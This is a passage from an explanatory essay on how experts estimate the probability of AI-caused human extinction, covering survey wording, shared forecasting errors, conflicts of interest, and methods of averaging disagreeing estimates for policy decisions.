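Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the numbers. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. But the psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasts of world events became less accurate when researchers replaced numbers with verbal phrases. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precision helped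 most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Researchers could check those forecasts against outcomes, so the result may not apply to extinction. Still, a reader can't tell whether "a serious risk" means 1 percent or 30 percent.

A less drastic remedy is to ask for more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the example of a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of a star, you might say one third. But you have evidence for a star on only one side in six and evidence against it on two, and you know nothing about the other three. Experts who answer 25 percent could be in very different positions:

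| Expert | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| Almost wholly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% |

The probability here is the evidence for the catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as how likely the catastrophe is. He admits that the extra answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable, but they could at least help distinguish respondents who wrote "5 percent" after weighing the arguments from those who wrote it with no idea of the answer.

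### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same dangers. It later went back to people from this sample and changed the form of the question. It showed them ten examples of known probabilities, among them a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then had to fill in the X in "1 in X". These were the median answers:

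| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The original 2 percent had looked sensible because it lay between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38 percent) and its AI experts (3 percent). Evidently, people can give a plausible-looking percentage and yet give a very different answer to another version of the question.

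The low figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, Karger says, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. An estimate of 1 in 30 million is also extreme. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that the typical AI expert in the tournament was right to estimate 3 percent should put the risk at no less than 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300.

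The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once. A better version would add two groups, one giving percentages after seeing the examples and one giving odds without them.

Examples can make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after he told her the figure for lightning. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Karger did not know whether examples help on average, and by September 2024 the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Even if the effect on AI researchers were thousands of times weaker, say a hundredfold cut, it would lower ESPAI's 5 percent to 0.05 percent.

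AI Impacts doubts that researchers who answered 5 percent meant something far smaller. Someone who thought the risk was 0.0001 percent and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. The other answers would also be hard to explain. Grace asks whether, if 5 percent meant less than 1, 10 percent meant less than 2, and what 50 percent meant.

This is a good reply to the idea that respondents were rounding up. It is less convincing if they used "5 percent" to mean "very unlikely", as Khan apparently did with 15. ESPAI's median is particularly sensitive to such answers. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 38 percent gave it 10 percent or more. If half of those who answered at least 5 but less than 10 had meant some tiny number, the share giving at least 5 would drop to about 48 percent, and the median would fall below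 5. The answers of 10 or more are harder to explain this way.

### Which expertise the question needs

People who write machine-learning papers know how to make a model perform better, but that skill may not help them estimate the risk of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in ESPAI, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". The survey did not ask them to justify their figures. He would rather see money go to research on each risk and benefit. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email.

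The question spans several fields. Machine-learning researchers can say something about whether machines will surpass people, and alignment researchers can say something about whether training will give those machines dangerous goals. Economists, political scientists and historians are better placed to judge whether companies and governments would hand such systems power, or manage to take it back. Biologists and students of disasters are better placed to judge whether anything could kill the last people on remote islands. A respondent who knows one of these subjects well has to guess at the rest, and those guesses can leave the overall estimate very uncertain. For example, if a researcher is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2050 but can only place the probability that it would then cause extinction between 0.5 and 50 percent, her overall estimate still covers a hundredfold range.

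Field found that many machine-learning researchers know little about even the parts of the argument closest to their own work. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, sociologists of technology would expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

Opinions could instead be weighted by general forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust either, because research in other fields has found that trained forecasters predict better than specialists. The tournament's results on short-term questions give this view little support, since the two groups did about equally well overall and the AI experts did better on questions about AI.

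Asking each group about the step it understands and then combining the answers would make more sense, but hardly anyone has done this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the risk into component probabilities for its scenarios and states that no known survey had asked experts for them. When the question is split, small errors in each step multiply, as they do in Carlsmith's six-step calculation. But readers could at least see which part of an estimate came from someone who had studied it.

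### A thousand answers from the same sources

Averaging the answers to a large survey tends to cancel out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone shares. Suppose each researcher's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive contains a personal error of about 10 years, different for everyone, and a common error of about 5 years because they have all read the same papers and seen the same demonstrations. Averaging 1,000 forecasts reduces the personal error to 10 ÷ √1000, or about 0.3 years, but the average is still off by about 5 years.

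If each forecaster has an individual error of 10 years and shares an error of 5 years with the others, the two combine to √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 years. Averaging reduces only the individual error, so the average of a large poll is still off by about 5 years. If forecasters had errors of 11.2 years but shared none of them, about five people, (11.2 ÷ 5)², would be enough to reach the same accuracy. A thousand researchers who share their sources are therefore about as accurate as five who don't, and polling another 9,000 would hardly help.

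Nobody has measured how much of the error in ESPAI is shared by respondents, but the 13-year shift in its date for human-level AI suggests that their forecasts move together. The wide spread of answers about extinction doesn't rule out a shared error, since answers can vary widely and still be too high or too low on average.

Some people also take their estimates directly from others. Karger remembers a participant in the tournament who based a forecast on the figures in Toby Ord's book, which put the risk from AI this century at about 10 percent. A superforecaster objected that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. A poll that includes people who borrowed Ord's figure partly counts his opinion several times. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that later forecasters will borrow the tournament's published medians in the same way.

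Shared information also changes how one should combine the estimates of people who disagree. Lohn imagines two experts, one who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 15 percent and one who puts it at 20. If they reached these figures from entirely separate evidence, and each would have said 50 percent without it, then both have found reasons for doubt, and together the reasons are stronger. The combined probability is

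(0.15 × 0.20) ÷ (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 4 percent.

But if both experts would have said 1 percent before looking at any evidence, both have found reasons for alarm, and the same method gives 81 percent. If they got their evidence from the same articles, neither adds to what the other knows, and a sensible compromise is around 17 percent. Surveys do not record what respondents would have thought without their evidence, or how much of it they share, so nobody can tell which calculation fits.

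A plain count of opinions doesn't depend on where the opinions came from. About 1,000 researchers answered 10 percent or more, and that count is the same whether or not they all got the idea from the same book.

### Interests and social pressure

A chief executive's claim that his product is safe is no evidence if he would make it whether or not it was true. The same goes for a company that would talk about extinction whatever it believed. With AI, nobody can tell which of these statements would benefit a company. Axios reports that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk at over 10 percent, people widely took his post for either a disastrous gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". If observers can't agree on whether a statement helped or harmed a company, they can't infer much about motive from it.

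People's conduct is not much easier to interpret than their stated probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have mentioned probabilities of about 10 to 25 percent and carried on developing AI. They may not believe those figures. Or each may expect his rivals to build the technology anyway and think the world will be safer if his own company is ahead. That belief is convenient for them, but it may be sincere.

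AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Some researchers suspect this influenced the survey questions, according to Scientific American. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to make the sample less biased. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

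Her reply addresses the suspicion that someone distorted the results, but funders can also influence which surveys exist. A foundation that worries about extinction will fund a survey that asks about it, and even honest answers can give the subject more prominence than it would otherwise have had. The interests of O'Donovan and colleagues, who study responsible innovation, probably influenced their survey too. They asked an open question instead and concluded that researchers and the public should talk more.

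Concern about what colleagues will think may also affect experts' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. They add that people often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, which makes it easy for them to imagine it changing the world for the worse. Some of the researchers interviewed in 2025 said that social pressure in universities can have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which pressure is stronger across the field. Narayanan and Kapoor leave possible reasons for underestimating the risk out of their essay because, they argue, those who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for lawmakers, but a reader who only wants the most accurate estimate has to consider errors in both directions.

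O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake. Applied strictly, this would exclude most of the people who have worked on the most advanced systems. It seems better to include their views and give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as warnings from employees whose shares would lose value in a slowdown, or reassurance from a safety researcher whose funding depends on the danger being taken seriously.

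### When experts differ a hundredfold

In the 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this was at least 100 times the estimate of the superforecaster at the 25th percentile. Both had spent months on the question, and a layperson cannot repeat their work.

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a novice can examine when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what credentials they have, whether they have an interest in the answer, and how often they have been right before. He added that a follower who would repeat whatever the teacher said should not count as additional agreement. His list is of limited help in this dispute. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, and LeCun disagrees with the other two. Both sides have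 an interest in the answer, and no one has a track record of predicting human extinction. That leaves the arguments, which a patient reader can follow at least in part, although superforecasters and experts who debated them for months mostly kept their opinions.

Philosophers also differ on how much disagreement should lower a person's confidence. David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. He thinks each should become much less sure of her answer. Thomas Kelly objects that if one of them has reasoned correctly, her reasoning still gives her answer some support. Adam Elga, who shares Christensen's general view, points out that it is harder to apply to large, messy disputes, because each side also thinks the other is wrong about many related matters and so has grounds for not regarding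 the other as an equal. Elga's point fits the sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 project, who differed over how fragile civilisation is and how far to trust long chains of reasoning.

A layperson with no opinion of her own may want to average the experts' estimates, but the result depends on how she does it. Suppose she trusts two experts equally, one who says 0.1 percent and one who says 10 percent. The average of the two probabilities is 5.05 percent. She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, so their geometric mean is 1 to √(999 × 9), or about 1 to 95. That is a probability of 1.04 percent, about a fifth of the other result.

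The gap grows if the first expert is more confident:

| Method | Experts at 0.1% and 10% | Experts at 0.0001% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 5.05% | 5.00% |
| Average the odds geometrically | 1.04% | 0.03% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense if the layperson thinks only one of the two experts has understood the situation but can't tell which. She then has an equal chance of facing a 0.1 percent risk or a 10 percent risk, which averages to 5.05 percent. The sceptic's degree of confidence barely affects the result. Averaging odds makes more sense if both experts are imperfect judges of the same evidence. For that case, Lohn recommends a closely related method, logarithmic pooling.

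The second method fails when anyone answers 0, because a single zero makes the whole average zero. An analyst would have to replace each zero with some small number. In ESPAI's 2022 survey, about a quarter of the answers on extremely bad outcomes were zeros, so replacing them with 0.1 percent instead of one in a million would make the final odds more than five times as high (1,000^0.25 = 5.6).

Whether experts have moved closer together can depend on the scale used to measure the gap. Karger says that during the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but as a ratio it shrank only from twelvefold to eightfold. He doesn't put much weight on the change, because news about AI safety at the time could also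 explain it.

Karger advises against choosing between the groups where possible. A decision-maker can instead work through the decision with each group's figure and see whether the answer changes. A hypothetical programme to monitor AI systems might cost 10 billion dollars and remove a tenth of the risk. A 0.1 percent risk is an expected loss of 8 million lives, so the programme would save 800,000 of them at 12,500 dollars each. At a 10 percent risk, it would save 80 million at 125 dollars each. US regulators typically value a prevented death at more than 10 million dollars, so the programme would be well worth its cost on either estimate.

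Suppose a long halt to AI development costs 100 trillion dollars, including delayed benefits, and halves the risk. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the halt costs 25 million dollars per life saved, which is too much by that standard. At 10 percent it costs 250,000 dollars, which is cheap. The halt also meets the standard at 1.04 and 5.05 percent, so a government that averages the two experts' estimates would go ahead with either method, but one that trusts only the sceptic would not.

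Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He added that, given this uncertainty, governments should also want policies that would work if the risk turned out to be high.

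Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) does not measure. The result in the halt example depends heavily on the assumption that a halt would remove half of the danger, and ESPAI's questions about extinction don't cover this. The 2025 study by MIT and the University of Queensland came closer, because its experts estimated each risk with and without practical precautions.
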